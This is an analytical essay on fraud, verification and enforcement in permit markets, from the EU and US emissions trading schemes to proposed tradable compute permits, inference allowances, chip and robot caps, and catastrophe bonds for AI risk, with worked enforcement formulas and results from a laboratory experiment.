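# Fraud and verification in tradable instruments for AI compliance

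## How tradable compliance instruments work and how they can be cheated

A tradable compliance instrument is a unit, such as a permit to emit one ton of a pollutant, that a firm needs in order to comply with a regulation and may buy from or sell to others. Governments use such units to regulate sulfur dioxide from power plants, carbon dioxide, lead in gasoline, the fuel economy of cars and fish catches. *Regulatory Trading* (Weisbach, 2023), a survey, found trading almost everywhere in environmental law but rarely outside it, and reported more than thirty-four carbon dioxide markets by April 2022. Some writers want to extend the idea to artificial intelligence. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), for instance, proposes tradable allowances for the computation that companies use to run their models. It is an open question whether such a market would need more or less policing by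 the state than ordinary rules do. The AI schemes are still proposals, so the evidence has to come from older markets.

The best-known design is cap-and-trade. The state sets a cap on the total quantity of whatever it wants to limit, issues allowances that add up to the cap and lets firms trade them. Each allowance is a right to emit or use one unit. At the end of the period, every firm must surrender enough allowances to the regulator to cover what it emitted or used. Surrendered allowances should never circulate again.

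### From issue to surrender

Suppose two factories emit 10 tons each and the state wants to halve the total. It issues 10 one-ton allowances, five to each factory. The first factory can cut its emissions for $80 a ton and the second for $120. These figures come from *Tools of the Trade* (2003), a guidebook by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the American sulfur dioxide market. If each factory cuts five tons, they spend $400 and $600, or $1,000 in total. Alternatively, the first can cut seven tons and sell its two spare allowances to the second, which then cuts only three. The cuts then cost $560 and $360, or $920 in total. Total emissions are 10 tons either way. Any allowance price between $80 and $120 leaves both factories better off, and at $100 each gains $40.

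If the cost per ton were constant, the factories would keep trading until the one that can cut more cheaply did all the cutting. In practice, the cost per ton tends to rise as a plant cuts more, so trading stops once the next ton would cost the same to cut at both. In Weisbach's version, two plants with 50 allowances each end up emitting 25 and 75 units. A regulator who knew both plants' costs could have ordered that split directly, but regulators rarely know them, and trading produces the same split without that knowledge. If the two plants had identical costs, they would gain nothing by trading.

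The regulator creates each of the two traded allowances in the registry, the official electronic record of who holds each unit and whether anyone has used it, and places it in the first factory's account. When the factory sells an allowance, the registry's software should check that the account numbers are right, that the seller owns the allowance and that nobody has already surrendered it. The software then moves it to the buyer's account. Meanwhile, both factories measure their emissions and write an annual report. *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2023) explains that in the European Union's carbon market, a verifier, which is a private firm officially accredited to check such reports, has to approve each report before it goes to the regulator.

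Each plant must then give up enough allowances to cover its emissions. In a sample account from EPA, a plant starts the year with 15,812 allowances, sells 3,201 more than it buys, gives up 11,867 for the tons it emitted and has 744 left, which it can keep for a later year if the program allows saving. A plant with too few allowances pays a fine. Some programs also have a make-good rule, which requires the plant to supply the missing allowances. The US sulfur dioxide program had both, with the fine at $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars.

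The regulator compares two numbers, the tons a factory emitted and the allowances it surrendered, and never has to approve how the factory made its cuts. This simplicity is a large part of the system's appeal, but it also means that anyone who can falsify either number can escape the rule.

### Credits, taxes, licences and certificates

The state issues allowances up to a total it has set, while a credit rewards someone for doing better than a baseline, which is an estimate of what would have happened anyway. That estimate is hard to check because it describes something that never took place. A landowner who promises not to cut down a forest may never have meant to cut it down. A plant permitted to emit 100 tons that has only ever emitted 70 may claim credits for the other 30, which EPA calls "paper credits". If it sells them, another plant can emit 30 tons more.

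Some credit systems avoid guessing about each project by awarding credits against a fixed performance standard, such as grams of lead per gallon of gasoline. This is easier to police, but it limits only the rate, not the total. Bornstein and Bedi point out that new firms can keep entering and earning credits, so in theory the number of credits has no limit. According to C2ES's *Emissions Trading in the U.S.*, a review of American programs, trading has worked best with clearly defined units that firms could trade without case-by-case certification. Allowances fit that description much better than project credits.

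Under an emissions tax, unlike a trading system, the state sets the price and the quantity of emissions adjusts. There are no tradable units to steal or use twice, but a taxed firm still profits from hiding emissions, so someone still has to measure them. EPA judged the administrative costs of the two approaches to be similar, and noted that Sweden's tax on nitrogen oxides required continuous emission monitors, as the American sulfur dioxide market did. Part of the burden that people attribute to trading therefore comes from charging by the ton.

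A licence is permission for a particular holder to do a particular thing. Factories in the EU carbon market need one as well as their allowances. This registration lets a factory carry on a polluting activity at one site, and the factory cannot sell it. In private certification, a private body attests that a company meets a standard, and the company gets some benefit from the attestation but has nothing to resell. Bornstein and Bedi describe a 2025 proposal by Dean Ball in which AI companies could opt into certification by private bodies, under government oversight, and receive protection from some lawsuits in return.

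### Six ways to cheat

Allowances and credits are open to at least six kinds of failure:

- False measurement: a firm reports less than it emitted and surrenders too few allowances.
- Empty credits: a seller obtains credits for a reduction, or a product, that never existed.
- Reuse: somebody puts a surrendered unit back on the market.
- Theft: an intruder gets into a registry account and moves the allowances out.
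- Tax fraud: a trader charges the buyer value-added tax on a sale and disappears without paying it to the treasury.
- Auditor failure: a verifier, often one that the firm itself chose and pays, passes a report that it should have rejected.

Calel and colleagues found traces of all six in the EU carbon market, though for false measurement the evidence is only statistical.

False measurement, worthless credits and reuse all let emissions exceed the cap. In the example of the two factories with 10 allowances, if the second emits seven tons but reports five, the two together emit 12 tons under a cap of 10. A worthless credit has the same effect if the regulator accepts it in place of an allowance, and so does an allowance used to cover two different tons. Cheating also hurts honest firms. Cheats need fewer allowances, so demand and prices fall, and a factory that invested in deep cuts earns less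 from its surplus.

Theft and tax fraud do not by themselves break an emissions cap. A stolen allowance still covers one ton, whoever surrenders it, and the loss falls on its former owner. In tax fraud, the allowances are usually genuine and the treasury loses the money. These crimes can still affect emissions indirectly. A government that compensated theft victims with newly issued allowances would exceed its own cap, and large-scale tax fraud can lower the market price, which weakens the incentive to cut emissions. But for anyone mainly concerned with the quantity of emissions, the amount of visible crime in a market is not a reliable sign of whether it met its target.

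Auditor failure does harm indirectly, by letting through frauds that break the cap, because false reports and empty credits normally have to get past a verifier. When a unit is reused, the failure is more likely to be in the registry's own check on whether that unit has already been surrendered.

### The argument for heavier enforcement

The case that a permit market needs a strong state behind it runs in four steps:

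1. A tradable unit has a cash value, so misreporting earns the market price.
2. Buyer and seller may both gain from a false unit.
3. Meters, registries and penalties depend on powers that only the state holds.
4. Trading therefore needs more state enforcement than a direct rule.

A direct rule here means one that tells each plant what equipment to install or how much it may emit, with no trading.

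EPA warns that sources might misrepresent their data because allowances have cash value. Tietenberg (2003), in *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons*, calls the income from permits a "two-edged sword", since it also rewards non-compliance. But breaking a direct rule saves money too. If the law limits each factory to five tons, the second factory saves $120 for every ton that it secretly fails to cut, and the first saves $80. With allowances at $100, both save $100, so trading reduces the temptation for the second factory and increases it for the first. The bigger change is that trading also rewards under-reporting by a factory that already meets the limit. Under the direct rule, a factory that has honestly got down to five tons gains nothing by reporting four. Under trading, it gains $100 because the false report frees an allowance to sell.

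Most buyers inspect goods because a defect would cost them money, but a factory that buys a credit for surrender only needs the regulator to accept it. Suppose a seller offers an empty credit for $70 when genuine units cost $100. The seller spends almost nothing, the buyer saves $30, and people outside the deal bear the loss. Neither party has a reason to complain, whereas a victim of theft wants the crime discovered, so fraud that breaks the cap should be harder to spot than fraud that robs an owner. The buyer does have a reason to look closely if the regulator can later cancel the unit and make the buyer replace it.

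A private company can build a meter, keep a database or run an exchange, but it cannot imprison anyone or fine a firm that never signed a contract with it, so trading systems generally need state powers. EPA's list of requirements includes a legal basis for the cap, automatic fines, criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly break the rules, and a working system of contracts and property rights. Voluntary schemes are a partial exception, because an employer's authority or a contract can replace the state, though only for those who agree to take part. Tietenberg mentions BP, which set up emissions trading among its own business units, and the Chicago Climate Exchange, which served organizations that had chosen to accept caps.

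The conclusion is the weakest step, because direct rules also require measurement and penalties. Weisbach argues that trading does not create measurement problems where there were none, though it may require the regulator to measure something different. An inspector can see whether a plant has installed a filter, but an emissions market requires measuring how much the plant emitted, which can be harder. A market can also trade something that is easy to count but less closely tied to the real goal. American wetlands markets often count acres, and Weisbach cites work suggesting that the country has lost some of the natural services that wetlands provide as a result.

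Trading also changes how regulators should choose which plants to inspect. Under direct rules, they can concentrate on the plants with the most to gain from cheating. Under trading, every plant faces the same market price and so gains the same amount from hiding a ton of emissions. Calel and colleagues conclude that a regulator can then do no better than inspect at random. Some early theory also suggested that trading could make enforcement harder. *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System* cites Keeler's result that violations may be greater under permits than under uniform standards, and Malik's that permits may cost more to enforce.

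### The argument for lighter enforcement

The opposing view is that the state can rely on prices and private checking for much of its work. Chávez, Villena and Stranlund (2008), in *The Choice of Policy Instruments to Control Pollution under Costly Enforcement*, start from the same uniform price and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about inspections. To target inspections well under direct rules, a regulator has to know which plants have high compliance costs, and those plants have an incentive to understate them. In a permit market, the regulator can observe the price and set one inspection rate for all firms. They find that, except in a special case, Malik's result holds only if the regulator already knows each firm's costs. Without that knowledge, firm-by-firm standards cannot cost less than permits for pollution control and monitoring combined. The proof assumes a perfectly competitive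 market, which a scheme with a handful of large participants would not have.

Experience gives this side some support. About 100 government staff across the United States worked on the sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide markets, and EPA reports that the sulfur program needed significantly fewer administrative resources than traditional regulation. EPA is not neutral about its own flagship program, and some of the cost had moved to the power companies, which paid for their own monitors. But that shift is partly intended, because trading makes compliance cheaper and regulators can require firms to spend some of the savings on proving that they comply.

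Calel and colleagues found that, excluding the chaotic first year, an average of only 1.2% of installations in the EU market were officially non-compliant each year. Regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines, but public records show only €2.1 billion. These results seem to support light enforcement, with two large reservations. Allowances were plentiful for much of the period, so complying was cheap. The non-compliance figure also measures only whether installations surrendered enough allowances for the emissions they reported, not whether those reports were true.

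Experience with fisheries suggests that a state that cannot enforce the rules of a market may not be able to enforce direct regulation either. Tietenberg cites a review of 37 fisheries with individual catch quotas, in which 24 saw fish stocks decline at least temporarily, largely because of poor information and illegal fishing under weak enforcement. Twenty of those 24 also had direct rules, such as closed areas and restrictions on vessels, which apparently failed too.

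### Three meanings of "more"

People who disagree about whether trading needs more enforcement are often talking about different things. One is how much enforcement costs the state in money and staff, perhaps with the firms' own spending added.

Trading also gives regulators more functions to perform than a direct rule, which needs no registry and no policy on how to tax permits. The EU authorities eventually had to tighten identity checks for account holders, change value-added tax rules, create a central registry and classify allowances as financial instruments. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP) likewise treats market oversight as a task that comes with the flexibility of trading. These tasks also require unfamiliar skills. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating a Carbon Market* observed that the US environmental regulator had far less experience supervising a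 trading market than the securities and futures regulators had.

The last is intrusiveness, meaning what data officials can demand from a company, which sites they can enter and whom they can prosecute. Trading can make regulation more intrusive in some ways and less in others. Under the American sulfur dioxide program, smokestacks had continuous monitors and inspectors made random visits, but each plant could choose its fuel and equipment without asking permission. By EPA's account, the program was cheaper to run than traditional regulation, though the government still had to maintain a registry and oversee a market.

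## The proposals to trade compute permits for AI

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. None of the published schemes for trading compute permits is in force. One would limit training, the process that produces a model. Another would limit inference, the running of a finished model for its users, and a third would limit the chips used for both.

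### Permits for high-stakes training

The scheme that aims most directly at safety appeared in February 2026 in Christoph's short article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. He points out that cloud companies already log and bill chip use by the hour, and argues that a regulator could therefore check compute much as it checks emissions at a smokestack. Tech Policy Press lists him as a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who researches compute governance.

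The regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, using a compute threshold and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute for those runs in a given period and auction permits, which developers could resell. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and its models' potential for misuse. Their findings would determine a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs for the same amount of compute.

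Christoph gives no formula, but the simplest reading is that the number of permits a developer needs is its compute times its multiplier. A run of 100 units would then take 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. At a hypothetical price of $1 million a permit, the lower multiplier saves $70 million. The scheme is meant to make safety work a way to cut costs, but a developer that gets a low multiplier without being any safer saves just as much.

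The multiplier also makes the total compute allowed under the cap depend on developers' scores. If the regulator issues 1,000 permits and every developer scores 0.8, together they can use 1,250 units of compute. If they all score 1.5, they can use only 667. Christoph describes a cap on compute, so his regulator would have to issue fewer permits as scores fell or accept that the limit would change with the evaluators' judgements. Letting safer developers use more compute may be a sensible policy, but the regulator would then need their scores as well as meter readings to check whether they had stayed within the cap.

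Enforcement would rest on random audits and escalating penalties, intended to "make compliance cheaper than evasion", rather than on watching every run as it happened. It is hard to judge how much policing this would take, because the article gives no audit rate, size of fine or make-good rule. Christoph suggests that auction revenue could fund auditors and evaluators in countries that lack them, and that groups of countries could recognise each other's audits. Mutual recognition would save developers money, but the scheme would be only as strict as the weakest auditor in the group.

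"Compute is not harm", he writes, and he wants permits to work alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses of AI. He expects disputes over which runs are high-stakes, and he expects developers to split their work into pieces that fall below the threshold. He also worries that governments could turn the monitoring into surveillance of private innovation. Trying to catch split runs adds to that risk, because officials can only detect that a developer has divided one large run into twenty small ones if they monitor runs the threshold was supposed to exempt and know who is behind them.

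Christoph answers that bank regulators tolerate similar problems when they weight capital requirements by risk, and that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all". This seems hasty. If some developers evade the permits, honest developers bear a cost that their rivals avoid, and the realistic alternative to a permit market is a direct rule, not no rule. His main evidence from carbon markets is that emissions covered by the European Union's scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, but this figure does not separate the market's effect from other causes.

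### Allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi published *AI Cap-and-Trade* in January 2026 and revised it in May. Their main concern is waste. They argue that companies improve their models by using ever more computation, which shuts out academics and small firms and raises emissions. They want a market that pays companies to be efficient. It would cover inference, which is a major source of revenue for AI companies and contributes disproportionately to AI's emissions. They leave out training because they think capping it would be unrealistic and would damage research.

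Every company above a set number of FLOP would receive free allowances each year, and it could sell the spare ones or save them. The allocation formula is A = O × B × C, where:

- A is the number of allowances the company receives, in units of power such as one megawatt.
- O is its output, meaning the number of FLOP it uses. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years.
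- B is a benchmark for efficiency, in watts per FLOP. (Joules would fit better, because a watt measures a rate and a FLOP is a count, but the logic is the same.)
- C is an "assistance factor", normally 1.

A company with an output of 100, a benchmark of 1 and an assistance factor of 1 receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.9 allowances per unit of output, it uses 90 and can sell 10. A less efficient company with the same output needs 1.2 per unit, so it has to buy 20.

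Bornstein and Bedi make the allowances free because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad, which they call "AI leakage". The regulator could raise C to discourage such moves or to reward clean energy. It could lower C for companies that use dirty energy, broke the rules the year before or behave like monopolists. Officials would have to judge the company to make each of these adjustments, so even this fairly mechanical scheme gives them a good deal of discretion.

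### The predicted fall in compute

The paper includes a proof that trading reduces computation. It starts with a company choosing how many FLOP, x, to use in a year. More computation reduces the model's errors, but with diminishing returns, so Bornstein and Bedi represent the errors as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP also costs an amount a for electricity, cooling and so on. The company wants errors and costs to be as small as possible together, so it maximises

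u = −1/x^k − ax.

One more FLOP reduces errors by k/x^(k+1) and costs a. The company keeps adding computation until the two are equal, which gives

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

Now suppose the company has allowances for F units of computation and can trade them at a price b. If it sells y units (a negative y means that it buys), it maximises

u = −1/x^k − ax + by, provided that x + y is no more than F.

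Since allowances are worth money and the model covers a single year, the company leaves none idle, and y = F − x. Substituting this in gives u = −1/x^k − (a + b)x + bF. The last term does not depend on x, so the only change is that each FLOP now costs a + b: the company pays for the electricity and also gives up an allowance that it could have sold. The best choice becomes

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)).

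This is smaller than before whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the company uses 10 units without the scheme and about 7.1 with it. The company may also end up better off. Without the scheme, its errors and costs add up to 0.2. If it receives allowances for 10 units, it sells 2.9 of them and the total falls to about 0.183. It breaks even if it receives allowances for about 8.3 units.

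The algebra is right, but the proof takes the price b as given. In a real market, the price depends on how scarce allowances are. Suppose that every company is identical and has allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.1 and sell 2.9, so there are no buyers. The price falls to zero, where every company is willing to use all 10 units, and the scheme changes nothing. To keep the price at 0.01, the regulator must issue each company allowances for only about 7.1 units. Errors and costs then come to 0.212, so every company is slightly worse off than with no scheme. Companies that differ in efficiency could still gain from trading, but the reduction in compute comes from the regulator being willing to issue fewer allowances than companies would otherwise use.

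The allocation formula makes that harder. F is fixed in the equations, but under A = O × B × C it grows with the company's output. A company that exactly meets the benchmark earns one more unit of allowances for each extra unit it runs. If it received those allowances immediately, it would pay a + b for the extra unit and get b back, so it would return to using 10. Averaging output over two years delays the extra allowances and weakens this effect but does not remove it.

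Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, and total FLOP to fall as a result. But a company can run as many FLOP as its allowances divided by the power it needs per FLOP. If the benchmark and the power it needs per FLOP both halve, it can run as many FLOP as before on half the power. That would serve Bornstein and Bedi's environmental aim well. For a regulator worried about what the models can do, however, the scheme would have the same weakness as the credits for lead in gasoline, because total computation could still grow.

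### Where a false report pays

These equations treat the limit on x + y as a constraint that the company cannot break, so the company behaves as if the regulator caught every violation. Bornstein and Bedi propose harsh penalties for companies that exceed their allowances, but they include no audits and assume that companies report truthfully.

The company in the earlier example receives 100 allowances and needs 90. If it reports an output of 120 instead of 100, it receives 120 allowances and can sell 30 instead of 10, without having saved any power. In most emissions markets, companies cheat by underreporting their emissions. Here, a company can gain both by understating its power use and by overstating its FLOP. Either makes it look more efficient, so the regulator has to verify both numbers.

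A simple cross-check would remove most of the gain from overstating output. If the regulator used the same FLOP figure to calculate what the company owed, at 0.9 allowances per unit, a company that reported 120 would owe 108 and have a surplus of 12. It would gain two allowances from overstating instead of 20. Auctioning the allowances, as Christoph suggests, would remove the gain altogether, because companies would no longer receive allowances for past output. But it would also lead to the relocation that Bornstein and Bedi hoped to avoid.

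Covering only inference also gives companies a reason to report inference as training. In the numerical example, a unit of inference costs the company 0.02, half of which is the value of the allowance. If the company can call the same unit training, it costs 0.01. The two can be hard to tell apart, because some training methods have a model produce large numbers of answers and then learn from the ones that score well. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a report on oversight by compute providers, describes how these providers could distinguish large-scale training from inference using information they mostly already have, but a developer that owns its data centers has no outside provider to check it. Christoph's scheme creates the opposite incentive, to report training as inference.

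### Chips and robots in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four colleagues published in July 2026, includes a much larger scheme. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group, which according to Semafor wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the scenario as a wish list, not another prediction.

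In the scenario, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to closely monitored special economic zones and limit growth in the production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes an American cap for 2032 of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. It also quotes a price of about $200,000 for a permit for one robot, which is that high because companies want many more than the cap allows. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that the proceeds from permits fund a dividend for citizens, which the review puts at $45,000 in 2032.

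If all 80 million robots needed a permit at $200,000 each, the permits would be worth $16 trillion, and anyone who ran an unregistered robot or used one permit twice would save $200,000 each time. There are also economic reasons to expect high prices. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat state-issued compute and robot permits as one of many ways to share the gains from AI. They predict that once AI can do every essential task, physical capital such as compute and robots will become the bottleneck on growth, and its share of all income will rise toward 100%. A permit to own some of that capital would then be among the most valuable things a government could issue.

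A regulator can count chips more easily than it can measure what they have computed, because chips are physical objects made in a limited number of factories, while a record of computation depends on the accuracy of the log. Robots are harder to count. The LessWrong review predicts serious disputes over what qualifies as a robot and calls the robot cap the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. Per-person limits would cut into China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many each country already has. The review therefore suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement for a year or two.

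Plan A might eventually extend trading to ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, someone might gather enough of it for a secret AI project. Governments could then put consumer chips under cap-and-trade or redesign them so that they cannot train AI. They could also do both and apply the cap only to chips of the old design. An advantage is that makers could avoid the permits by selling a safer product, but inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could undo the redesign.

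The plan assumes a state that can do all this. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that state capacity "is specific to particular tasks" and that governments cannot simply unlock it when they become frightened enough. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centers, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. This objection applies to any strict control of compute, with or without trading. It also counts against the idea that a market could make up for a weak state, because Plan A's market would begin only after governments had built the inspection system.

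### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Some writers propose trading the risk of an AI disaster instead of the right to use compute. Their model is the catastrophe bond, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) sets out how an AI version might work. Investors pay money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays them an annual coupon. The investors get their money back unless a disaster meets the bond's definition, in which case they lose it and it goes toward the damage.

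The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. If five large developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would pay for about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Part of each coupon would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices, so a safer developer would pay less.

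Investors could trade these bonds, but they are not permits, because a developer does not surrender them to a regulator or gain the right to more compute by issuing more. They would be tied to compliance only if a government made a minimum amount of cover a condition of a licence, as the article suggests it could. Unlike the buyer of an empty credit, investors who rely on a false safety rating may lose their whole investment, so they have a reason to check it. The developer still has a reason to inflate its rating, as it would under Christoph's multiplier.

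The hard part may be deciding when the bond pays. One reader of AI Frontiers asked how a contract could define an AI "controlling" resources if they were held in a fund under the name of a human who did what the AI wanted. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) would let each developer write its own definition and rely on investors to demand a higher return when the definition is vague. That could work if investors can tell a weak definition from a strong one, but they would depend on auditors' ratings to do so. They would also have little past data, which AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies as the core difficulty in insuring AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that catastrophe bonds cannot replace standard setting, underwriting and auditing. Trading these bonds would therefore also depend on inspections that somebody else has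 to provide.

### Limits and charges without trading

Many other economic proposals for AI involve no tradable unit. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, focus on insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence, though they think large AI incidents might lead to a market in catastrophe bonds. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*, use an auction to encourage companies to deploy compliant models. An article in Lawfare proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other developers should cover the rest, in shares that might depend on their compute, model size and revenue. Developers could not sell these shares, but if the shares depended on compute, a developer would still save money by under-reporting it.

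Proposals for international limits on compute also tend to rule out trading. Keep the Future Human, a book-length case against building superintelligence, calls for a hard cap on the computation used for any one neural network and a limit on the rate of computation. Draft treaty language has similarly set a number of FLOP above which nobody may train a model. Under such caps, a developer cannot buy the right to exceed the limit, even if other developers stay well below it.

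Sammet and Wale proposed taxing developers according to the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it, to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence. A reader's reply gave the reason for preferring a ceiling. The reader objected to the comparison with carbon, where a price on each unit makes sense because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one. In AI, the reader argued, most of the danger comes from the first company to train a more powerful model. Perhaps fewer than five companies could do this, so the reader thought it would be simpler to make them ask an international body for permission.

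This is a serious difficulty for tradable permits too. Under a cap of 1,000 units, ten developers might each train a model with 100, or one might buy all the permits and train a single model with 1,000. If the units were tons of carbon dioxide, the effect on the climate would be the same either way. With compute, the single large run would probably produce a more capable model than any of the ten, and trading makes that run possible. Christoph's evaluators could give very large runs a higher multiplier, but a rich enough developer could still pay. To rule the run out, the regulator would need to limit the size of each run as well as the total, and enforce that limit as a direct rule alongside the market.

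## How much enforcement a permit market needs

Christoph hopes to make compliance cheaper than evasion. Economists worked out long ago that this depends on the price of a permit, the size of the fine and the chance that a cheat pays it.

### When complying costs less than cheating

Sigman (2010), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy*, starts from a firm that makes two separate choices: how much to emit and how many permits to surrender. Its violation is the gap between the two. Suppose the firm is one permit short. It can buy the permit at the market price, p, or it can save the money and hope that nobody notices. The detection probability, d, is the chance that the regulator finds the violation and punishes it. In that case the firm pays a fine, f, and under a make-good rule it must also surrender the missing permit, which costs another p. Cheating therefore costs d(f + p) on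 average, and a firm that cares only about average costs will comply if

p < d(f + p), which is the same as d > p/(f + p).

Without the make-good rule, the condition becomes d > p/f. A fine below the permit price then deters nobody, even if the regulator catches every violator, because paying the fine is cheaper than buying the permit. Some economists like this arrangement and call it a safety valve, since it stops the price of permits from rising above the fine. But a regulator trying to hold a firm limit on compute would in effect be selling exemptions from that limit.

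In the first period of the European Union's carbon market, from 2005 to 2007, the fine was €40 a ton and the average price of an allowance was €18. The regulator therefore had to catch more than 18/(40 + 18), or 31%, of violations. When the price peaked at €30, that share rose to 43%. The table applies the same formula to the other fines and prices that Sigman collected, and to an invented AI case.

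| Market | Fine | Permit price | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon, 2005–07, average price | €40 | €18 | 31% |
| EU carbon, 2005–07, peak price | €40 | €30 | 43% |
| EU carbon, 2008–09, average price | €100 | €17 | 15% |
| EU carbon, 2008–09, peak price | €100 | €29 | 22% |
| US sulfur dioxide, 2008, average price | $3,337 | $380 | 10% |
| US sulfur dioxide, 2008, peak price | $3,337 | $550 | 14% |
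| Invented AI case, low fine | $100 million | $200 million | 67% |
| Invented AI case, high fine | $800 million | $200 million | 20% |

Suppose an AI developer needs $200 million worth of permits for a training run, and a violator who is caught must pay a fine and still buy the permits. If the fine is $100 million, the regulator has to catch two violators in three to deter cheating. If it can catch only one in five, the fine has to exceed $800 million. In general, the fine must be larger than p(1 − d)/d, where p is the price of the permits and d is the probability of detection. This minimum grows quickly as detection gets worse, reaching $1.8 billion at 10% and $3.8 billion at 5%.

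The required detection rate also rises with the permit price, so a stricter cap needs stricter enforcement. Sigman illustrates this with a 2009 US climate bill. EPA estimated that barring foreign carbon credits from the proposed market would nearly double the allowance price. If the fine were five times the higher price, allowing the credits would reduce the necessary detection rate from about 17% to 9%. An AI regulator that tightened its cap over concerns about new models would push the permit price up, and would need to raise the fine or catch a larger share of violators to keep developers compliant.

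Whistle-blowers can supplement inspectors. According to Sigman, they are often employees of the offending firm and account for a high share of the serious environmental violations that come to light. A large training run needs engineers, data center staff and usually outside suppliers, any of whom might report a violation. Such reports could raise d at little cost to the state, as long as the law protects the people who make them.

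### Fines that a company cannot pay

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that high fines can replace expensive monitoring. Taken literally, this would let the AI regulator catch 1% of violations and fine each offender just over $19.8 billion. Governments rarely go nearly this far. Sigman suggests that such fines may seem unfair or be politically impossible, that offenders will spend more on lawyers to fight them, and that a firm cannot pay more than it has.

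The less a firm can pay, the higher the probability of detection must be to deter it from cheating. If a firm can pay at most A, the fine and the missing permits together cannot cost it more than A, so the probability of detection, d, has to exceed p/A, where p is the price of the missing permits. A developer that is missing $200 million of permits and can pay at most $500 million would need to face a more than 40% chance of being caught, however large the legal fine.

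The money may also be gone by the time the regulator asks for it. Regulators told Calel and colleagues that some failing companies in the EU market sold their remaining allowances before declaring bankruptcy. A few waited to collect the next year's free allowances and sold those too. Some regulators tried to recover the debt from the liquidator, but often they could only close the account.

An AI developer could also avoid paying fines by training through a subsidiary that rents chips and owns almost nothing. Lawmakers could make the parent company liable or require a deposit before a training run begins. They could also threaten managers with prison, which still deters them when their company is insolvent. Among EU countries, the maximum prison sentence for misreporting emissions ranges from none to ten years.

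### Why inspectors lose their targets

Fixed limits give inspectors a reason to target particular firms, but a permit market removes that reason because every firm faces the same price. Stranlund and Dhanda derive this result in *Endogenous Monitoring and Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System*.

A firm that already emits slightly more than its permits allow can shrink its violation by one ton either by emitting less or by buying a permit. Any firm that can trade cuts emissions until cutting another ton would cost as much as a permit, so both options cost the permit price, p. The firm then compares p with the expected penalty on its last ton of violation. All firms face the same price and penalty schedule, so a firm's own technology does not affect how much it violates.

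This means that if a factory installs cleaner equipment and its emissions fall by 10 tons, it sells 10 permits and its violation stays the same, as long as the permit price doesn't change. Similarly, if inspectors visit one factory more often, it buys more permits and does not cut its emissions. Two firms that face the same inspections and penalties should cheat by the same amount, even if one is much dirtier than the other.

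Stranlund and Dhanda conclude that a regulator with a fixed budget should spread its inspections evenly, unless some firms cost more to audit or face weaker penalties, for example because local courts are lenient. Their model has many firms, none of which can influence the price, and each firm cares only about its average costs.

### Testing the theory with students

Murphy and Stranlund (2007), in *A laboratory investigation of compliance behavior under tradable emissions rights*, tested this with students at the University of Massachusetts, who played in groups of eight for twelve five-minute rounds. The students earned money by producing an imaginary good and needed a permit for every unit, but the software let them produce more than their permits covered. Half the students earned more from extra production than the other half. After each round, the computer audited each student with a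 known probability of 35% or 70%, and the penalty per unit rose with the size of the violation. Students could trade permits in 36 sessions but not in another 24, where their permits worked as a fixed limit.

The difference between the two systems was close to what the theory predicts. In one treatment with few permits and moderate penalties, students under fixed limits were predicted to exceed them by five units if they were high earners and by one if they were low earners. The actual averages were 4.1 and 1.2. With trading, both groups were predicted to be three units over, and the averages were 3.1 for high earners and 2.0 for low earners.

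The rest of the gap was related to who was buying permits. When the experimenters gave most of the permits to the high earners, so that the low earners had to buy them, the low earners cheated more. Overall, buyers' violations were about 0.7 units larger than sellers'. Murphy and Stranlund considered whether sellers were attached to permits they already owned, had some control over the price or disliked risk, but found none of these explanations satisfactory.

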